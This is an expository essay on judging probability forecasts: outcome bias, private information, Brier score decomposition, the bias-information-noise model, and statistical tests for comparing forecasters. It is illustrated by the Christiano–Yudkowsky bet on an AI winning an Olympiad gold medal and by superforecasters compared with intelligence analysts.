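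In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician chose to operate. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and both equally in the rest. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to matter. Seven said no, but their ratings also favored the successful versions.

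A second experiment, with 41 people, found differences of 3.5 to 5 points on a scale from −30 to 30. Baron and Hershey suspected that a patient's death draws attention to the arguments against operating. The participants' ratings of those arguments supported this explanation in some cases but not others.

Perhaps people assumed that a real physician would have known more than the description mentioned. The third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, which made this explanation less plausible. In one, a man gives up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Forty people rated his decision at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated a decision to take the safe option about 5 points higher if the rejected gamble would have lost.

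In the fourth experiment, 29 people judged physicians' competence as well as their decisions. Baron and Hershey told them that other staff performed the operations, so a death couldn't reflect on the physician's skill as a surgeon. They also left out the competence ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. Good outcomes still raised the average competence rating by 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

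In the last experiment, 111 students had good reason to judge a decision more harshly after a win than after a loss. Each imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one version, the other student chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is a mistake after a win but makes sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red cards. Yet when the other student won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the other student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The remaining participants didn't change.

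These were small samples of students, and in many comparisons the outcome didn't sway people at all, but the effect appeared in all five experiments. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment in a preregistered study of 692 people recruited online and found the effect again. The experiments concern decisions rather than probabilities, but a person who judges a forecast after the event faces the same temptation to judge it by the outcome.

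### "I could not have known"

Forecasters can also excuse themselves too easily. After the event, the outsider may say that the test was private and that they could not have known. This fully defends a forecast of 20%, but not one of 5%. The insider says 65% a quarter of the time and never goes below 5%, so an outsider can reach 5% only by assuming that the test will be negative.

An ideal outsider's forecast already averages over what insiders might know, as the tower property requires, and here that average is 20%. An outsider who hasn't seen the result has good reason not to say 65%, but should still account for the chance that the result was positive.

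The outsider doesn't need to know that the test exists, because the event's one-in-five rate already includes the cases in which a test would have come back positive. Private information is harder to allow for when the event has never happened before, because there is no record of how often it happens. The outsider then has to consider what other people might know and how likely they would be to keep it to themselves.

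Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and public signs appear before half of such events and at no other time. If no signs have appeared, the probability falls to 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. A forecaster who says 1% because there are no public signs is treating their absence as much stronger evidence than it is. The probability would fall that low only if signs appeared before about 95% of such events. If the event then happens and turns out to have been prepared in secret, the secrecy explains why the forecaster saw no signs, but a forecaster who knew that such preparations are often secret should still have said about 11%.

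### Learning why the event happened

What people learn afterwards can change how surprising an event seems. If the outsider said 20% and people later learn that the test was positive, the event no longer seems surprising, though the outsider's evidence still supported 20%. If they learn that the test was negative, the event surprised the insider too.

Consider again the reviewer of the 8% forecast, who after the event gave a 27% probability that the forecaster's evidence had supported 8% and a 73% probability that it had supported 50%. Suppose the event could have happened in two ways. The chance of it happening through an accident was 6%, whatever the evidence supported. The chance of it happening through a gradual build-up was 2% if the evidence supported 8% and 44% if it supported 50%.

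| | Evidence supported 8% | Evidence supported 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 70% | 30% |
| After the event, cause unknown | 27% | 73% |
| After learning that it was an accident | 70% | 30% |
| After learning that it was a build-up | 10% | 90% |

If an investigation finds that the event was an accident, the reviewer should return to 70% and 30%, because the accident was equally likely either way. If it finds a build-up, the case against the forecaster becomes stronger. A reviewer who knows only that the event happened has to average over both explanations.

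### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

A bet about AI illustrates these points. In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of advanced AI, discussed how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which teenagers attempt six very hard problems over two days. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

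The stakes were what Christiano called "epistemic credit", which he measured as the difference between their log scores:

$$\log_2 \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit if it happened}, \qquad \log_2 \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits if it didn't.}$$

Yudkowsky would gain one bit if there was a gold medal, and Christiano would gain 0.13 bits if there wasn't. The amounts are so unequal because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. Even if 16% was the right probability, Christiano would get the better score 84% of the time, and Yudkowsky would gain only 0.05 bits on average. If 8% was right, Christiano would gain 0.04 bits on average. Christiano wrote that a larger portfolio of bets would be better.

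Christiano also objected to the words "at least". If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky might want credit for having believed something higher than 16%, but if none did, he would be penalized only for a forecast of 16%. A forecast of 30%, for example, could gain him 1.9 bits but could also lose him 0.39. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano decided to treat the forecast as exactly 16%.

One bit is a factor of two, and people disagreed about what that factor should apply to. Christiano first wrote that someone who had given the two men equal weight as forecasters should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold medal, and otherwise give Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. A commenter replied that this was far too strong, since neither of them seemed to have put much effort into the question, and suggested factors of about 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano mostly agreed and moved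 his claim to a footnote.

The factor of two is right for the two stated probabilities. If a reviewer thought it equally likely that the evidence in early 2022 supported 8% or 16%, a gold medal should change this to 33% and 67%. But observers cared more about whose general view of AI was better, and the stated probabilities were a poor guide to that. As Christiano pointed out, the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's. Suppose that with more thought, Christiano's general view would have led to 12% and Yudkowsky's to 14%. A gold medal would then favour Yudkowsky's view by a factor of only 1.17. The commenter's 1.05 is a guess at the factor for their general views, which is the more relevant one.

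People could also learn more about AI from the result than about the two forecasters. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. He expected to learn much less about whether progress usually follows trends, because theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate.

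One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, even if they knew nothing about particular theorem-proving projects then under way. The commenter later added that this belief didn't rest on inside evidence either. During the 2021 discussion, Christiano had said he was trying to set aside what he knew about the laboratories' plans, though he admitted that others had no particular reason to trust him on this.

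If a gold medal was won, someone who had said 40% because they knew about a promising secret project would have beaten Christiano's 8% by 2.3 bits, but that wouldn't show that he had misread the public evidence. But if well-informed people with no secrets were above 16%, private information can't explain why he was at 8%. The commenter offered only an impression of what those people thought, so the comment is weak evidence against Christiano's number.

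### The 2025 result

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a discussion thread that reproduces the announcement, the model worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded its proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result on 21 July in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The Olympiad's own coordinators had graded that model's work. Christiano later confirmed that the event had happened, so Yudkowsky won his bit.

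In the same thread, one commenter said that the result "was obviously going to happen" and was no news to anyone paying attention. Another replied that a prediction market had given it only about a 40% chance shortly beforehand. Much of the surprise had worn off by July 2025, but this dispute doesn't affect the bet, because the score depends on what the two men said in early 2022.

In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a more detailed case that the medal was uninformative. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. On a scale where 50 is "brutal", Chen rated five of the six problems at 25 or below and the other at 50. Since 2000 only one other Olympiad had included so many easier problems. Both companies' models solved the five easier problems and failed on the other.

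AI systems had already solved harder problems. A Google model had solved one rated 30 from a US competition, and an earlier, specialised Google system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. The 2025 problems were therefore either within AI's existing abilities or far beyond them, with none in between that could have revealed a new ability. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because the models wrote five proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission each.

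This argument concerns what someone who knew the state of AI in spring 2025 could learn that summer. It doesn't cancel Yudkowsky's bit, because the forecasts came before three years of progress that made such a result possible. It does weaken the medal as evidence about the two men's views, because winning gold depends partly on which problems the organisers choose. Christiano had allowed for this after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He found that an AI might win gold in a lucky year without being able to solve the hardest problems, so he gave 8% to a gold medal but only 4% to an AI solving the single hardest problem. Neither company's model solved the hardest problem in 2025, and Yudkowsky had given no probability for that.

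How the AI systems won also bears on the verdict. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano described his earlier thinking in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. He had mainly imagined a traditional theorem prover winning gold in a year when it required few points. Instead, language models won it with proofs in ordinary prose, in a year when it took five complete solutions. That counts against his picture of how AI would progress. But he had also thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems, and the problem that neither model solved was one of these.

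The best evidence that 8% was too low for what Christiano knew in 2022 comes from the same comment, which he wrote before anyone knew the result. He said that people often overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and that he had done so here. This and a wish to stay consistent with his earlier, even lower estimates had pushed his final number down. He didn't think that this was the main explanation, because public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Even an ideal forecaster should see progress that fast about one time in ten, so the speed alone doesn't show that he made a mistake. The wish to be consistent is evidence of a mistake, because it gave him no information about when an AI would win.

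## Telling missing information from bad judgment

A forecaster can score badly because they had little evidence or because they misread the evidence they had. You can't tell which from a single forecast. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Nate Silver's 70% forecast of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016, where nobody will ever know what kind of error, if any, he made. Over a long series of forecasts, you can compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened. When a forecaster has little information but reasons well, the events they give a 20% chance still happen about 20% of the time, whereas events that a poor judge repeatedly gives a 65% chance may also happen only 20% of the time.

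### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into three terms. Group the forecasts by the number stated. Suppose that out of $N$ forecasts, the forecaster said $P_k$ on $n_k$ occasions, and the event happened on a fraction $f_k$ of those. If $\bar f$ is how often the event happened overall, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

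The reliability term measures poor calibration, so despite its name, lower is better and zero is perfect. Higher resolution is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

The formula follows from averaging the scores within each group, then across groups. In a group where the forecaster said $P$ and the event happened a fraction $f$ of the time, the average score is $(P-f)^2 + f(1-f)$, by the same algebra that shows honest reporting is optimal. Across groups, the $(P-f)^2$ terms average to the reliability. The $f(1-f)$ terms average to $\bar f(1-\bar f)$ minus the variance of $f$, and that variance is the resolution.

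Here are the terms for 400 repetitions of the test-result example, with frequencies exactly as expected. They include a new forecaster, the guesser, who has only the outsider's evidence but says 65% in a random quarter of cases and 5% in the rest.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 20% always | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Insider | 65% or 5% | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.16 | 0.0925 |
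| Overconfident insider | 99% or 1% | 0.0301 | 0.0675 | 0.16 | 0.1226 |
| Guesser | 65% or 5% at random | 0.0675 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.2275 |

The outsider's score is 0.0675 worse than the insider's, entirely because of low resolution, as expected when a forecaster lacks information. The guesser scores another 0.0675 worse than the outsider, entirely because of bad reliability. The event follows 20 of the guesser's 100 forecasts of 65% and 60 of the 300 forecasts of 5%, so it happens 20% of the time in both groups.

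Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same terms by comparing three scores. Reliability is how much the score improves when we replace each stated probability with the observed frequency. Resolution is how much better that recalibrated score is than the score for always stating the base rate. This method works for any scoring rule. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* proves that under a proper rule, reliability and resolution are never negative. Under the log score, the insider's resolution is the 0.27 bits that the test is worth on average.

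Recalibration cannot improve resolution, as Zhu and Ebert point out. Correcting the guesser's numbers, for example, produces 20% every time.

The base rate is often too easy a benchmark. Siegert scored computer forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, made one to three months ahead. Summers were getting warmer, so a simple forecast based on the previous summer beat the long-run average. The computer forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees relative to the long-run average, but only 0.043 degrees relative to the simple forecast. Likewise, to measure how much someone's private information improves their forecasts, we should compare those forecasts with the best public forecast.

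Small samples can also give misleading results. If a forecaster never states the same number twice, every group contains one forecast, and recalibration replaces each forecast with its outcome. The forecaster then appears to have perfect resolution, and all the error appears to come from poor calibration. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that, more generally, a decomposition calculated from a sample exaggerates how much recalibration could improve the score. Analysts usually group nearby forecasts to reduce this problem, though the three terms may then no longer add up exactly to the score.

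### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's reliability term combines different kinds of misjudgement. Someone with the outsider's evidence who always says 65% is consistently too high, while the guesser is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The BIN model of Satopää and colleagues separates consistent error (bias) from erratic error (noise).

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the difference between missing information and bad judgment. Suppose forecasters estimate the probability that both tosses land heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%. Someone who has seen the first toss should say 50% if it landed heads and 0% if it landed tails. A biased forecaster who has seen neither toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%. A noisy forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one and says 50% or 0% based on that. The informed and noisy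 forecasters each say 50% half the time and 0% half the time, but only the informed forecaster's answers are correlated with the outcome.

In the full model, every event has a hidden quantity $Z^*$, the sum of all past and future signals about it. The event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. A forecaster forms an impression $Z$ of this quantity, and the three components are

$$\text{bias } \mu = E[Z]-E[Z^*], \quad \text{information } \gamma = \text{Cov}(Z,Z^*), \quad \text{noise } \delta = \text{Var}(Z)-\gamma.$$

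The forecaster reports the probability $\Phi\!\left(Z/\sqrt{1-\gamma}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Satopää and colleagues fix the variance of $Z^*$ at 1, so information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing the outcome.

They assume that the hidden quantities follow normal distributions, that questions are independent, and that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise. They also assume that these values and the base rate are the same for every question. Finally, they assume that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Forecasters who did know would correct for them, and their corrected forecasts would look exactly like those of an unbiased, noise-free person with less information.

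The data came from a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency. Thousands of people gave probabilities for questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Satopää and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and they coded each so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. They mainly analysed the forecasts people held 30 days before the outcome. Each year the organisers named the top 2% of participants superforecasters and invited them to work together in elite teams the next year.

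The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.08. On the same 140 questions, untrained people working alone scored 0.19, and ordinary teams with training in probability scored 0.14. Because bias, information and noise interact, the effect of improving one depends on which others have already improved. Satopää and colleagues therefore averaged its effect over all six possible orders. Their figures imply these shares of the superforecasters' advantage:

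| Comparison group | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 32% | 17% | 50% |
| Trained teams | 30% | 19% | 51% |

About half of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise and less than a fifth from more information. The share for bias is the least certain. Satopää and colleagues were almost sure that the superforecasters had less noise and more information than both the untrained individuals and the trained teams, but gave only a 90% probability that they were less biased than the individuals and 73% for the teams. In the last ten days before an outcome, the superforecasters were more biased than the trained teams because their forecasts were too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were taking risks to finish first.

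Private knowledge can matter more than the low share for information suggests. IARPA chose varied questions, from bond yields to Arctic sea ice, to measure general forecasting ability with as little influence from specialist knowledge as possible. In a contest where some people had seen a private test, information could account for much more. The model also counts only the information that people use, so the insider's colleague, who sees every test result and ignores them all, would count as uninformed rather than as a poor judge.

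Satopää and colleagues also tried the model on people predicting how computer players would behave in a repeated game. Some people saw about twice as many rounds as the others, some saw rounds with random errors, and some saw rounds with errors all in one direction. The model's estimates matched these changes in information, noise and bias. That supports the method, although Satopää and colleagues admit the noise term could still absorb other effects that the model leaves out.

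If noise is the main problem, averaging several people's forecasts should help, because random errors partly cancel. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets also reduced bias and extracted more information from participants.

### How many questions a comparison needs

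Luck can easily decide a short contest. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) lists forecasts for the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series, which the Washington Nationals won four games to three. The average Brier scores work out to 0.302 for FiveThirtyEight's forecasts and 0.295 for the Las Vegas betting odds. An imaginary fan who gave the Nationals between 60% and 80% in every game scores 0.274. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than all three.

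Economists often use the Diebold-Mariano test to judge whether a difference in scores is larger than luck would explain. For each question, subtract one forecaster's score from the other's to get a difference $d$. Then divide the average difference by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $\hat\sigma$ estimates how much the differences vary, adjusted for any correlation between them. If the two forecasters are equally good on average and $n$ is large, this ratio falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, so a ratio outside that range is significant at the 5% level. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, Diebold and Mariano (1995) designed the test to work with many measures of accuracy and with forecast errors that are biased or correlated.

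Holzmann and Eulert prove that if both forecasts are ideal and the information sets are nested, the test will eventually detect any extra information that changes the forecasts. Without those conditions, a significant result shows only that one forecaster scored better. The test would also detect the guesser's disadvantage against the outsider, even though missing information doesn't cause it. We also need to know the forecasters' calibration to find out why their scores differ.

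In the test-result example, there are four possible score differences:

| Test result | Event | How often | Outsider's Brier score minus insider's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Happens | 16.25% | 0.5175 |
| Positive | Doesn't happen | 8.75% | −0.3825 |
| Negative | Happens | 3.75% | −0.2625 |
| Negative | Doesn't happen | 71.25% | 0.0375 |

The average is 0.0675, and the standard deviation is 0.235, more than three times as large. Suppose we want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the insider's advantage, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent questions we need is approximately

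$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.235}{0.0675}\right)^2 \approx 95,$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 25 questions, the power is only about 30%. With 50 it is 53%, and with 200 it is 98%. Under the log score, about 75 questions would give 80% power. And this is an insider whose test provides 42% of everything there is to know about the event. A smaller advantage can take far longer to detect.

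Correlated questions provide less evidence than independent ones. Satopää and colleagues compare them to exam questions where one answer hints at another. If every pair of score differences has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 95 questions are worth about nine, and no number of questions is ever worth more than ten. It is less serious if the correlation exists only within small groups. If questions come in separate groups of five, with a correlation of 0.25 inside each group, we need about 190 questions instead of 95. Many questions about AI progress depend on the same few developments, so the number of questions in a contest can greatly overstate the evidence.

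In an example from finance, Holzmann and Eulert simulated forecasts of the loss that an investment should exceed only 1% of the time. One forecaster knew the long-run distribution of returns, and the other also used recent returns. For losses over one day, using recent returns improved the average score by 31%, with a test statistic of 38.9. For losses over 66 days, the improvement was 2% and the statistic only 0.3, even with 100,000 forecasts. Recent returns are less informative about such a long period, and consecutive 66-day periods overlap almost completely, so 100,000 of them contain far fewer independent outcomes.

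An average can also hide temporary differences. If one forecaster is better in the first half of a series and the other is better by the same amount in the second, the average difference is zero and the Diebold-Mariano test detects nothing. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, instead look for the largest difference within short, moving stretches of the series. In a long-running survey of professional forecasters of the US economy, they found that the professionals did better than simple statistical methods mainly in recessions, which are usually short, and about as well as those methods in calmer times. An insider whose information matters only in rare crises could show the same pattern.

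### Checking results as they arrive

The figure of 95 questions applies only if we choose the number in advance and test once. People following a public contest tend to look at the scores after every question. Suppose the forecasters are equally good, and people declare a winner as soon as an ordinary test is significant at the 5% level. They will wrongly declare one much more than 5% of the time, and given enough questions they are practically certain to.

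Choe and Ramdas solve this problem with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals calculated after each question for the average difference in expected scores so far. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned moment. The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider, and there is a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true average difference up to that point. Observers can therefore check as often as they like and stop at any time, including when the result looks good. The main method requires a score with fixed limits, such as the Brier score, but it works even if the questions differ and the forecasters' abilities change.

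They also measure the evidence with an "e-process", which we can think of as the wealth of someone who starts with £1 and bets against a hypothesis, such as "A is no better than B on average". If the hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, so the bettor's expected wealth is at most £1 whenever they stop. The chance that their wealth ever reaches £40 is at most 1 in 40. Testing both "A is no better" and "B is no better" in this way gives a total error rate of at most 5%.

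Choe and Ramdas used these methods to compare FiveThirtyEight with the Las Vegas odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds were better on average, but the confidence sequence didn't show this clearly until roughly the 10,000th game.

### Testing an outsider before any outcome

We may not need to wait for outcomes if we can ask an insider. The insider's forecasts should, by the tower property, average 20% over the cases where the outsider says 20%. If they average 30% and the insider is right, the outsider's forecast was too low.

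This test needs fewer cases than one that uses outcomes. Suppose that tests come back positive in 42% of cases instead of 25%, so the outsider should say 30%. To detect the error with 80% power at the 5% level, we would need about 137 outcomes or about 58 of the insider's forecasts. We need about 2.4 times as many outcomes because they vary more around the outsider's number. In the original example, the outcomes have a variance of 0.16, while the insider's forecasts have a variance of 0.0675. The difference of 0.0925 is luck that even the insider can't predict, and using the insider's forecasts removes it from the comparison.

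*Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2022) proves a more general result about proxies, which are quantities used in place of the outcome to score forecasts. If a proxy has the same expected value as the outcome, given everything known when the forecasts were made, then replacing the outcome with the proxy leaves the expected difference between two forecasters' scores unchanged. If the proxy also varies less than the outcome, the Diebold-Mariano test becomes more powerful. The theorem covers forecasts of averages, including probabilities, since a probability is the average of an outcome recorded as 1 or 0.

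Holzmann and Klar's main application is the volatility of financial returns, which nobody can observe directly. In one simulation with 1,000 daily forecasts, one forecaster used the correct type of model and three used cruder ones. When Holzmann and Klar scored the forecasts using each day's squared return as a proxy for volatility, the test statistics comparing the correct type with the others were between 0.8 and 1.0, far from significant. With a more precise proxy built from five-minute returns, the statistics rose to between 3.5 and 4.0.

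We can use an insider's forecasts in the same way to compare two outsiders. Suppose one says 20%, which is correct, and the other says 30%. To tell which is better with 80% power, we need about 500 outcomes but only about 210 insider forecasts.

This comparison works only if the insider is unbiased. If the insider's forecasts are 10 percentage points too high on average, a good outsider will look 10 points too low, and collecting more forecasts will only make us more confident in the wrong conclusion. Overconfidence can cause the same problem. The overconfident insider, who says 99% or 1%, averages 25.5% instead of 20%, just enough to make the 30% forecaster look better than the 20% forecaster. These extreme forecasts also have a variance of 0.18, higher than that of the outcomes, so the saving disappears too.

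Selective reporting also invalidates the test. If insiders share their forecasts only after positive results, every forecast we hear will be 65%. And if the outsider knows something the insider doesn't, the insider's average forecast may differ from the correct one in cases where that knowledge matters.

We also can't use the insider's forecasts to decide whether the insider is better than the outsider. If we replace the outcome with the insider's forecast $Q$, the outsider's Brier score minus the insider's becomes $(0.20-Q)^2$. This is never negative, so the insider always scores at least as well as the outsider.

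The saving is largest when the insider knows hardly anything that the outsider doesn't. Their ideal forecasts would then be nearly identical, so a handful of cases would reveal any error. But the test would mostly compare one person's judgement with another's, and we would need some other reason to trust the insider's, such as good calibration on earlier questions whose outcomes are known.

### What good calibration can hide

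*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* notes that a forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated. For example, if it rains every second day, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, even though the previous day's weather is enough to predict the rain perfectly.

This forecaster needs to know how often it rains, but calibration is possible without even that knowledge. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can get as close as we like to calibration in the long run, for any sequence of events. Their method uses only past forecasts and outcomes, so it requires no knowledge of the subject. It works even against an opponent who knows the method and chooses each outcome to make the forecaster look bad.

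The method has to involve chance. If the opponent could predict each forecast exactly, they could ruin the forecaster's calibration by making the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and preventing it otherwise. In a simple version, the forecaster records how often the event followed each number. Suppose the event has happened more than 30% of the time after forecasts of 30%, and less than 40% of the time after forecasts of 40%. The forecaster picks one of these two numbers at random. If the event happens, the record improves if the forecast was 40% and worsens if it was 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the reverse is true. The opponent must choose the outcome without knowing which number will be picked, so they can't keep damaging the record.

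A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands the subject. Holzmann and Eulert describe an even cruder trick. A bank has to name a loss it will exceed on only 1% of days. It names an impossibly large loss for 99 days and an absurdly low one on the hundredth, so it exceeds its stated figure exactly 1% of the time even though its figures are useless.

We can make the check stricter by sorting the cases by something the forecaster knew. Holzmann and Eulert prove that if the bank's figures are ideal, the days when its losses exceed them must be unrelated to anything in its information set. The bank's trick fails because the excesses always fall on the hundredth day, which the bank knew in advance. The rain forecaster fails when we sort the days by the previous day's weather, because it never rains after a wet day and always rains after a dry one.

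Sorting the forecasts by test result also reveals the bad judgment of the insider's colleague, who sees the test but always says 20%. The result doesn't count against the outsider, who never saw the test. A fair check therefore needs a record of what each forecaster had seen when they made the forecast.

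## Comparing forecasters with unequal access or different dates

In theory, someone who knows everything you know and more should forecast at least as well as you do, if you both use your evidence perfectly. Intelligence analysts are a good practical test of this because they can read both secret reports and newspapers.

### Classified access and the "30%" claim

The Good Judgment Project won the IARPA tournament with volunteers who used public information. At the same time, analysts inside the US government traded on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where they could also use classified material. Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and several colleagues compared the two on 139 questions that ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project,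 the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market, with a Brier score of 0.15 against 0.23. The tournament used Brier's original scale, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), so always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.5.

In a better-known version of this result, superforecasters beat analysts with classified access by 30%. David Ignatius published that figure in the Washington Post in November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed, so he must have got it from somewhere else. Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Barbara Mellers, later gave the margin over the classified market as "25 or 30 percent". *Superforecasters*, a Good Judgment white paper (Karvetski, 2021), put the superforecasters' advantage at over 30%.

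But Goldstein's study had no separate forecast from superforecasters. The project's winning method combined a few dozen of them with many more ordinary volunteers. A year later, Good Judgment found no significant difference between this method and a prediction market made up only of superforecasters. This is indirect evidence that superforecasters would also have beaten the analysts, but nobody compared the two groups directly.

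A more serious objection is that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. The project's algorithm gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological test results, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The analysts had only their market, which seems to have had little trading. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that the project also ran a prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The researchers also chose the winning algorithm after seeing the results of about twenty, although several others came within 2% of it. Nobody knows how the analysts would have scored if their forecasts had been combined with the same algorithm.

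The analysts may not have been experts on the questions either. In the discussion of that review, Christian Ruhl, co-author of a white paper on forecasting platforms, notes that a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from work, while the project's volunteers received $150 gift cards for a year of forecasting.

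The comparison between the two markets is the closest to like with like, and it shows almost no difference. Either the secret material contained little relevant to these questions or the analysts didn't get much out of it. Ruhl favours the second explanation and cites experiments on the "secrecy heuristic", people's tendency to give information more weight because it is secret. The extra weight can more than cancel the information's value. Suppose a classified report should move the outsider's 20% up to 30% half the time and down to 10% the other half. Used properly, it improves the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15. A reader who overreacts and moves to 50% or 5% has an expected score of 0.171, which is worse than the 0.16 expected without the report.

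*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) provides a little direct evidence on what analysts gain from reading classified reports. Five analysts gave their own forecasts, read intelligence reports on the same questions, and estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. Reading the reports didn't make them more accurate on average. Stastny and Lehner also concluded that the analysts' market was more accurate than the reports, but Mandel (2019) disputes this in *Too soon to tell*. Analysts whose own forecasts were less accurate also attributed less accurate forecasts to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of scores. The reports' apparent accuracy therefore depended heavily on who was reading them, and five readers are too few to average out the differences between readers.

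This is consistent with the theorem about nested information, which assumes ideal forecasts, but it means we can't treat access to more information as proof of accuracy.

### A forecast's date is part of its information set

Suppose the private test in our example becomes public on Wednesday. The outsider should say 20% on Tuesday and either 65% or 5% on Thursday, depending on the result. If they remember what they knew on Tuesday, they now have the same kind of advantage over their earlier self that an insider has over an outsider. Thursday's forecasts will score 0.0675 better on average, although the forecaster hasn't become any better at forecasting.

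Some private access is early access to what everybody will know later, such as when staff at an AI company see a model's results months before its release. In these cases, comparing an insider's forecast with an outsider's is the same problem as comparing a late forecast with an early one. We need the date of each forecast as well as the number.

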